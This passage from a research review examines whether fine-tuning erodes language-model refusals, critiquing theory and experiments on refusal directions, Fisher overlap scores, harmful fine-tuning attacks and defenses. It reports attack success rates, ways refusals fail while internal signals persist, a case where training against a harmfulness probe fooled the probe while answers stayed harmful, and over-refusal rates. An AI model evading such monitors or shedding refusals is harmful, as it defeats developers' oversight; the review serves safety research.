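In the curved example, the safe region follows the training path. All three parts of the alignment instability condition hold at the start, yet almost no safety is lost. Here γ = 1 and ρ = 2, so the corrected condition does not guarantee any loss of safety. The fourth-power law needs this extra condition, which the main theorem omits.

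The appendix also considers rotation only in unprojected training. To show that rotation defeats a fixed projection, one would have to prove that the sensitive directions turn towards the path that projected training takes. The curved example shows only that this can happen.

The main text also has two simpler mistakes in its constants. The main result puts the growth in safety loss at λγ²t⁴ or more, but γ already includes the sensitivity through F^½. In the straight example, γ = c√λ = 1, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct loss of 0.125 at t = 1. Multiplying by λ again would give 12.5, which is a hundred times too large. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. The main text also omits a factor of √λ₁ that the appendix includes in the term for initial overlap. Neither mistake changes the exponent, but the published formula would give the wrong number for a model's loss of safety.

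### What the experiments measured

The experiments test parts of the theory, but not the fourth-power law. The steep decline in the Fisher eigenvalues, which Springer and colleagues computed from 100 safe completions, supports the first condition. For the rest, they built an overlap score. They flatten each weight update into a list of numbers, compress it to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and calculate

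overlap score = wᵀFw

where w is the compressed update and F is the Fisher matrix compressed the same way. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
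| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

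With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the first three datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples did nearly as much damage as the bad advice, but their scores weren't clearly higher than those of the harmless datasets. An earlier study had chosen these examples because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

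That exception matters because it is the only one of the four risky datasets whose content is harmless. A developer could spot bad medical advice by reading it, but needs a warning about data that looks ordinary, and the score worked least well on that kind of data. In Qwen, the score was also low for mathematics, even though training on mathematics raised harmfulness to 3.42.

With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA's intruder dimensions change the leading directions, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also say all the fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama left the score at 1.10, about where it started.

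The score has other limitations. It quadruples when an update doubles in length, so the risky datasets may have scored higher partly because they produced larger updates. The compression also adds noise. After compression to 4,096 numbers, an update orthogonal to 100 sensitive directions would still appear to have about 2.4% of its squared length inside them. The calculation also needs the finished update, so it can't assess a dataset before training, though it can flag a model before anyone tests its behavior.

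The overlap score also can't show how an update got into the sensitive directions, because it would be high whether the path pointed there from the start or curved towards them later. To test the fourth-power law, one would save checkpoints during a single run and measure how far the model's probabilities on safety examples had moved. If the law holds, the loss should rise about 16-fold whenever training time doubles, compared with fourfold for direct overlap. Refusal rates would be a poor substitute, because a small change in probability can suddenly turn a refusal into an answer.

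One would also have to measure the bend. Springer and colleagues consider the Hessian too expensive to compute for models of this size, but the condition requires only the product Hg, which one can estimate from two gradients:

Hg ≈ (gradient at θ₀ + sg − gradient at θ₀) / s

for a small number s. Estimating γ on a real model therefore looks feasible, at least for the leading Fisher directions.

### Later work

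The original paper described damage as inevitable under the three conditions. A later abstract with Springer among its authors (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) makes more modest claims. It is listed as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, a title that belongs to a different subject. The abstract presents the three conditions as sufficient for damage, and says that curvature "can induce" drift into sensitive regions and that static protection "can fail". It keeps the fourth-power result, and the experiments it mentions again concern the Fisher matrix as a proxy for safety loss.

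Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, derive a quadratic law instead, for safety loss over a series of fine-tuning tasks. Their predictions closely matched the measured losses across 30 tasks on Llama-3-8B (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect match). The two laws can both be right, because the fourth power applies only when the initial overlap is close to zero. If successive updates keep moving the weights in the same sensitive direction, the total movement grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the loss grows as the square of that number. A good match between predicted and actual losses mainly supports the formula ½ δᵀFδ, which both papers use.

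Another approach is to limit the total change in the model's behavior, whatever path training takes. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, set a budget for how far the model's output probabilities may move from the original model's, measured as a KL divergence and averaged over general prompts. For small updates, the budget becomes ½ δᵀFδ ≤ budget, with F computed on those prompts, and the most efficient direction is

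δ ∝ −F⁻¹g

Suppose F = diag(1, 100) and the task gradient g is (−1, −1). Ordinary training would move the weights equally along both directions, but −F⁻¹g is (1, 0.01), which moves them very little along the second, more sensitive direction. Unlike a projection, this method penalizes movement in sensitive directions without forbidding it. If a developer enforced the budget by measuring the actual divergence during training, that measurement would also include any drift caused by curvature.

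In their experiments, however, Yuan and colleagues neither compute F⁻¹g nor enforce a budget. They train selected layers, measure the divergence afterwards and compare the results. The table shows Qwen3-8B after training on translation, with general ability measured on mathematics, coding and reasoning tests:

| What they trained | KL divergence | Change in translation score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
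| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 42.2 |
| All layers | 0.32 | −5.0 | 4.4 |
| LoRA | 0.11 | −6.3 | 34.5 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | 39.1 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +3.3 | 42.3 |

The last three models moved about equally far from the original, but only one improved at translation, and it kept its general ability. So the amount of drift alone doesn't determine what a model learns or forgets.

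Yuan and colleagues don't test refusals, and an average over general prompts could easily miss a change in them. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the divergence on harmful prompts rises by 10, the average rises by only 0.01. To protect refusals, a developer would need a separate divergence budget for harmful requests.

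## Does a preserved subspace guarantee preserved behavior?

A preserved subspace does not guarantee preserved behavior. A model can stop refusing while its internal refusal signal survives, and it can refuse more often after its refusal direction has rotated. Large movements of the subspace often accompany changes in behavior, so they are a good reason to test a model, but a small movement doesn't make testing unnecessary.

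We need to check both whether preserving the direction is sufficient to preserve refusals and whether it is necessary.

### How refusals can fail while the direction stays put

Suppose a model refuses whenever

a·s − c > 0

where s is the activation along the refusal direction, a is how strongly later layers respond to it, and c is the pull towards compliance. Training can change any of the three:

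| | s | a | c | a·s − c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | +1 | refuses |
| Stronger pull towards compliance | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | complies |
| Weaker response in later layers | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | −0.2 | complies |
| Weaker signal, stronger response | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2 | +1 | refuses |

Projecting activations onto the refusal direction measures only s, so it can't distinguish the first three models and would wrongly flag the last one. A defense that only holds s fixed still lets training change a and c. An exact null-space constraint on every matrix prevents this by fixing the model's whole response, but only for the protected prompts.

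### A refusal signal that no longer decides the answer

Guo and colleagues provide the best-known evidence against sufficiency. They gave Llama and Qwen models extra safety training, which lowered the attack success rate to zero, and then fine-tuned them on harmless Alpaca examples. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

| | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
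|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| with about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| with about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

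LoRA protected the models well at 100 examples but much less at 5,000. Part of the protection at 100 examples may reflect how little the models had learned. With batches of 32 and five passes over the data, 100 examples give about 20 training steps, compared with nearly 800 for 5,000 examples. The table also shows that a lower starting rate doesn't mean more durable refusals, since the 256 extra safety examples left Llama worse off after every kind of fine-tuning.

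Guo and colleagues examined the Llama model with the most safety training by treating the activations at each layer as if they were the final output. They compared the scores of the most likely refusal word and the most likely compliance word, and found that the compliance signal overrides the surviving refusal signal. In the toy model, this corresponds to a rise in c.

This doesn't quite test whether preserving a subspace is enough to preserve behavior. The scores measure how far activations point towards particular output words, and those directions may not match the refusal direction. The researchers didn't extract a refusal direction before and after fine-tuning, so it may have moved too.

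They also tried to find where the model switched from refusing to complying by using activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at one layer with another model's. At the first position of the answer, inserting the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusal and compliance scores. The reverse swap made the safe model comply. But after the final layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into word scores, so replacing that activation nearly replaces the answer, whichever layer the switch began in. Replacing only what the final layer adds to the running total from earlier layers would be more informative.

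Their Fisher measurements also point to the final layer, where the largest safety eigenvalue grew 11-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. These measurements have a similar weakness, because they use gradients computed with refusals as the target answers. Once a model stops refusing, those answers become unlikely and tend to produce larger gradients, especially near the output. The growth could therefore be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause.

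The broken models were easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Just starting each answer with an apology lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind refusals had survived. That is plausible, but an apology makes a refusal the likely continuation in almost any language model. A better control would be to give the same ten safety examples to a base model that had never learned to refuse.

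A preserved subspace may also be one that safety training did not create. Lee and colleagues found that harmful and benign prompts stay separable after refusals disappear, but that they are almost as separable in base models without safety training.

### Hidden safety mechanisms in reasoning models

In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that when models are trained to reason at length before answering, their strong reasoning abilities mask the safety mechanisms without removing them. Their main examples are two models that DeepSeek made by training Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion) on reasoning data.

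Prompts alone made both models safer. Adding examples of safe answers to the Llama version's prompt lowered its rate of harmful responses from 33% to 17% on one benchmark and from 29% to 1% on another, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%.

The researchers then removed weights that mattered for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. Both models became clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. This is more direct evidence for masking, but the test favored that explanation. The researchers used examples from one of the two safety benchmarks to decide which weights to spare, and results on the other to decide how much to remove. Removing reasoning weights could also make a model too incompetent to give a harmful answer.

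These may also not be the original safety mechanisms. Li and colleagues note in their discussion of earlier defenses that DeepSeek didn't build these reasoning models from safety-trained ones. If so, the models may have had no earlier refusal mechanism to mask, and their tendency to refuse could have come from the reasoning data.

Their repair method, SafeReAct, works well however one explains it. It uses LoRA to move the model's activations on harmful prompts towards those of the pruned model, while keeping its activations on reasoning examples close to their original values. On the first benchmark, harmful responses fell from 33% to 0% in the Llama version and from 45% to 1% in the Qwen version, and mathematics accuracy dropped by one point in each. In a medical model, harmful responses fell from 66% to 6%, with a three-point loss on medical questions. Because the repair works by changing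 the activations on harmful prompts, it is evidence against preserving whatever geometry a fine-tuned model happens to have.

### Small movements can do a lot of damage

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, ran a stricter test of sufficiency by training a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its weights or activations could move. When they limited the weights, harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, although the distance moved hardly changed (0.90 and 0.88). When they limited the activations, harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% between steps 120 and 480, again with almost no change in distance. Ordinary harmless training moved both the weights and the activations further than the constrained training did.

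So the total distance moved is a poor indicator of safety. This doesn't show whether preserving a particular subspace would work, because the constraints limited movement in all directions together. A model can stay within a small total distance and still move mostly along the refusal direction.

Lu and colleagues also confined harmful training to random rank-1 updates:

ΔW = baᵀ

where a is a random, fixed input direction and training can change only b. Harmful training succeeded in every trial. They conclude that there are far too many harmful directions to block individually. However, b can point in any output direction, including along the refusal direction. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need a special input direction, but it doesn't show that one could get around a defense that blocks the right outputs.

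### Refusals after the direction has rotated

The case against necessity can be made exactly, with no experiment. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), a paper on when different weights give the same model, describes how to rotate a model's running total of activations without changing any output. Let R be a rotation matrix, and replace every activation h with Rh. Each matrix W that reads the activations becomes WRᵀ, and each matrix that writes to them becomes RW. Since RᵀR = I,

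(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

and each layer computes what it did before. The normalization steps don't interfere because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. (Any learned scaling factors first have to be folded into the neighboring matrices.)

If R turns the refusal direction by 90 degrees, the rotated direction has a cosine of 0 with the original, yet the model gives exactly the same answers. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, explains that the same R has to apply to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. Fine-tuning is very unlikely to do this by accident. So preservation isn't strictly necessary, but we can't infer from this how often refusals survive a rotation that fine-tuning actually produces.

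Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the most useful experiment on that question. They used the same two models and three tasks as in their SafeLoRA tests, with 5,000 examples per task. In some runs, they added the same 500 stored examples to every round: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. They trained on these examples with two methods, separately and together. "Matching" is dark experience replay, which trains the model to reproduce the original model's word scores. "Refusal training" trains it on the stored refusals and helpful answers.

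The table gives averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on harmless requests chosen to look dangerous.

| | | Cosine with original direction | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| | Matching | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| | Refusal training | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| | Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |
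| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| | Matching | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| | Refusal training | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| | Both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% |

A low attack success rate doesn't require keeping the original direction. In both models, refusal training rotated the direction most and gave the lowest attack success rate. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning rotated it less but left the model far less safe.

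Matching kept the direction in Mistral almost fixed and preserved the original behavior fairly well, including its vulnerability to attacks. The attack success rate was 46.7% after matching, compared with 52.1% for the original model. Refusal training didn't preserve Mistral's behavior. It made the model much more cautious, and the model refused two thirds of the harmless requests in the test.

The better evidence that a preserved subspace doesn't guarantee preserved behavior comes from comparing matching alone with matching plus refusal training in Mistral. The cosines are nearly the same (0.976 and 0.960), and so are the lengths of the directions (2.92 and 2.85). Yet the attack success rates differ by about 40 percentage points, and so do the over-refusal rates. Adding refusal training made the model refuse many more requests, both harmful and harmless, while hardly changing the direction.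 In the toy model, that would be a lower c or a higher a.

Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama also suggests that a direction can keep causing refusals in a model that refuses much less often. Ablating the model's own refusal direction removed 69% of its refusals before training and 65% afterwards, so the direction had a similar effect. But the share of harmful test prompts that the model refused fell from 97% to 64%.

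After refusal training, by contrast, ablating Llama's own direction removed almost none of its refusals, perhaps because another direction or layer now produced them. Even without fine-tuning, Llama's refusals seem harder to remove than those of some other models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), editing one layer to remove a single direction ended all refusals in an OLMo model and a Qwen model, but only lowered Llama's refusal rate from 90% to 47.5%.

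The wording of the stored refusals could also matter. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that repetitive openings concentrate refusals in a few directions in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. More varied openings can spread them out and make them harder to ablate. Llama's own refusals use stock phrases, so training on more varied ones might have had this effect. Repeating the experiment with stored refusals that all begin the same way could test this.

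### Does refusal move to a different layer?

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a move in one Mistral-7B model. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with R2D2, which trains a model to refuse harmful prompts while repeatedly updating those prompts to get around its defenses. At each checkpoint, they searched several layers for the direction that best controlled refusals without greatly changing answers to safe prompts.

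| | Best layer, R2D2 | ASR, R2D2 | Over-refusal, R2D2 | ASR, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 24 | 0% | 100% | 64.0% |
| Step 50 | 23 | 0% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Step 100 | 24 | 0% | 100% | 57.0% |
| Step 250 | 0 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Step 500 | 0 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% |

The early scores are perfect only because the model refused every prompt, including the safe ones. As it began to answer safe prompts, it also answered more of the harmful ones. The table uses a fixed set of attacks, but attacks designed for the step-500 model succeeded 61.3% of the time.

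Lan and colleagues interpret the jump from layer 24 to layer 0 as a reorganization of refusal. I would expect ablating a direction that carries refusals to weaken them, but ablating a three-dimensional subspace at the new layer made the model refuse more. At step 500, it lowered the attack success rate from 25% to zero and raised over-refusal from 22.8% to 96.8%. The search score of the best direction had also fallen by almost half. The jump may therefore mean only that the search no longer found a good refusal direction in the later layers.

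They also argue that the amount of drift doesn't explain safety, because the refusal subspace rotated by up to 53 degrees in ordinary training and 43 degrees in R2D2. But the model that drifted more was also less safe, as the drift hypothesis predicts. The ordinary run on its own is a better counterexample, because its attack success rate ended slightly lower than it started despite the rotation.

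### When preservation does predict behavior

Several experiments support a link between preserving the subspace and preserving safety behavior. With *RefusalGuard*, stronger penalties kept activations closer to the original subspace and steadily lowered the attack success rate. ProCon's penalty also made models safer.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the same pattern for a defense called SAFEHOLD. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability that five models would begin a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and SAFEHOLD brought it back to 0.34–0.77. The directions representing harmfulness turned an average of 54.4 degrees from those in the original models without the defense and 20.4 degrees with it. SAFEHOLD doesn't directly control any angle, so the link between smaller rotations and more refusals is unlikely to be an artifact of the training objective. It could still be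 a side effect of keeping the whole model closer to its starting point.

The choice of direction to measure also matters. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. A monitor that tracks only the harmfulness direction in those layers could miss that a model no longer refuses requests it still represents as harmful.

Preservation predicts behavior best when it covers nearly everything that determines the answer. Lu and colleagues penalized changes in the final activation on just eight harmful prompts:

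L = L_task + λ × (average of ‖h_now − h_start‖²)

where h is the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. The model converts this activation directly into scores for the first word of its answer, so holding it still fixes the combined result of s, a and c. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful data. On average, 5.7% of answers to new harmful requests were harmful with the penalty and 70.7% without it, while task performance was about the same. Vaccine, a defense meant to limit drift in the model's internal representations, left the rate at 62.5%.

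This result is good for the defense but only weakly supports the subspace hypothesis, because the final activation is so close to the output that preserving it is almost the same as preserving the first word. Surprisingly, eight prompts were enough to protect refusals of many others.

### Using drift as an early warning

Drift can appear before behavior changes. In the toy model, if s falls from 2 to 1.5, the total falls from +1 to +0.25 and the model still refuses, so a behavioral test would not detect the drift. If s then falls to 1.25, the total is about −0.13 and the model complies. A developer who had measured the first drop could have stopped training or tested the model more thoroughly.

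Suppose such an alarm goes off when the cosine drops below 0.95, a threshold I chose after seeing Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's data. Their results suggest it would flag ordinary fine-tuning and refusal training in both models. Ordinary fine-tuning made both models less safe, while refusal training made them safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, so the alarm would not show whether a model had become more dangerous. It would also miss the Mistral model trained with both methods, whose over-refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 60.5%.

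Drift could also help identify risky training data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranks harmless examples by how much they are expected to weaken safety. Training on the 1,000 riskiest examples clearly shifted the models' activations on harmful prompts in the layers most sensitive to safety. In Llama models, training on the 1,000 least risky examples hardly shifted those activations. But the riskiest examples made models more willing to help with phishing and disinformation without significantly changing their responses about physical harm, a difference that an average over all harmful prompts would hide.

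An alarm should also have a separate threshold for each model. In the guard models that Hossain and colleagues tested, most of the drift was in the last third of the layers, and the same amount of drift went with different refusal rates. A developer could calibrate the threshold by fine-tuning several copies of a model on different data and measuring each copy's drift and behavior.

A measure also becomes a less useful warning if training optimizes it. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes training models to satisfy a fixed classifier of harmful activations. Training moved the activations to the safe side of the classifier's boundary, but the models' answers stayed largely harmful, and the activations still encoded the harmfulness. A developer who penalizes drift along one direction during training should therefore check the result with a different measure,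 preferably a behavioral test.

### Refusal is only part of safety

Most of these experiments treat safety as refusing harmful requests, or at least not answering them harmfully. But a model can keep a high refusal rate and still become more dangerous. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which refused most of their test requests, and found that the answers it did give could become more toxic. One fine-tuned version produced a death threat, which the original model had not produced. Checking that the refusal direction is preserved wouldn't necessarily reveal this. It also wouldn't reveal a change in traits such as hallucination, which in the persona vector experiments could stay high while the attack success rate fell sharply.

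The models are also small by current standards. Guo, Lu, Lan, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran their main tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues repaired models with 32 billion parameters but reported only their behavior, not their activations, so the result doesn't show whether the same geometry holds at that size.
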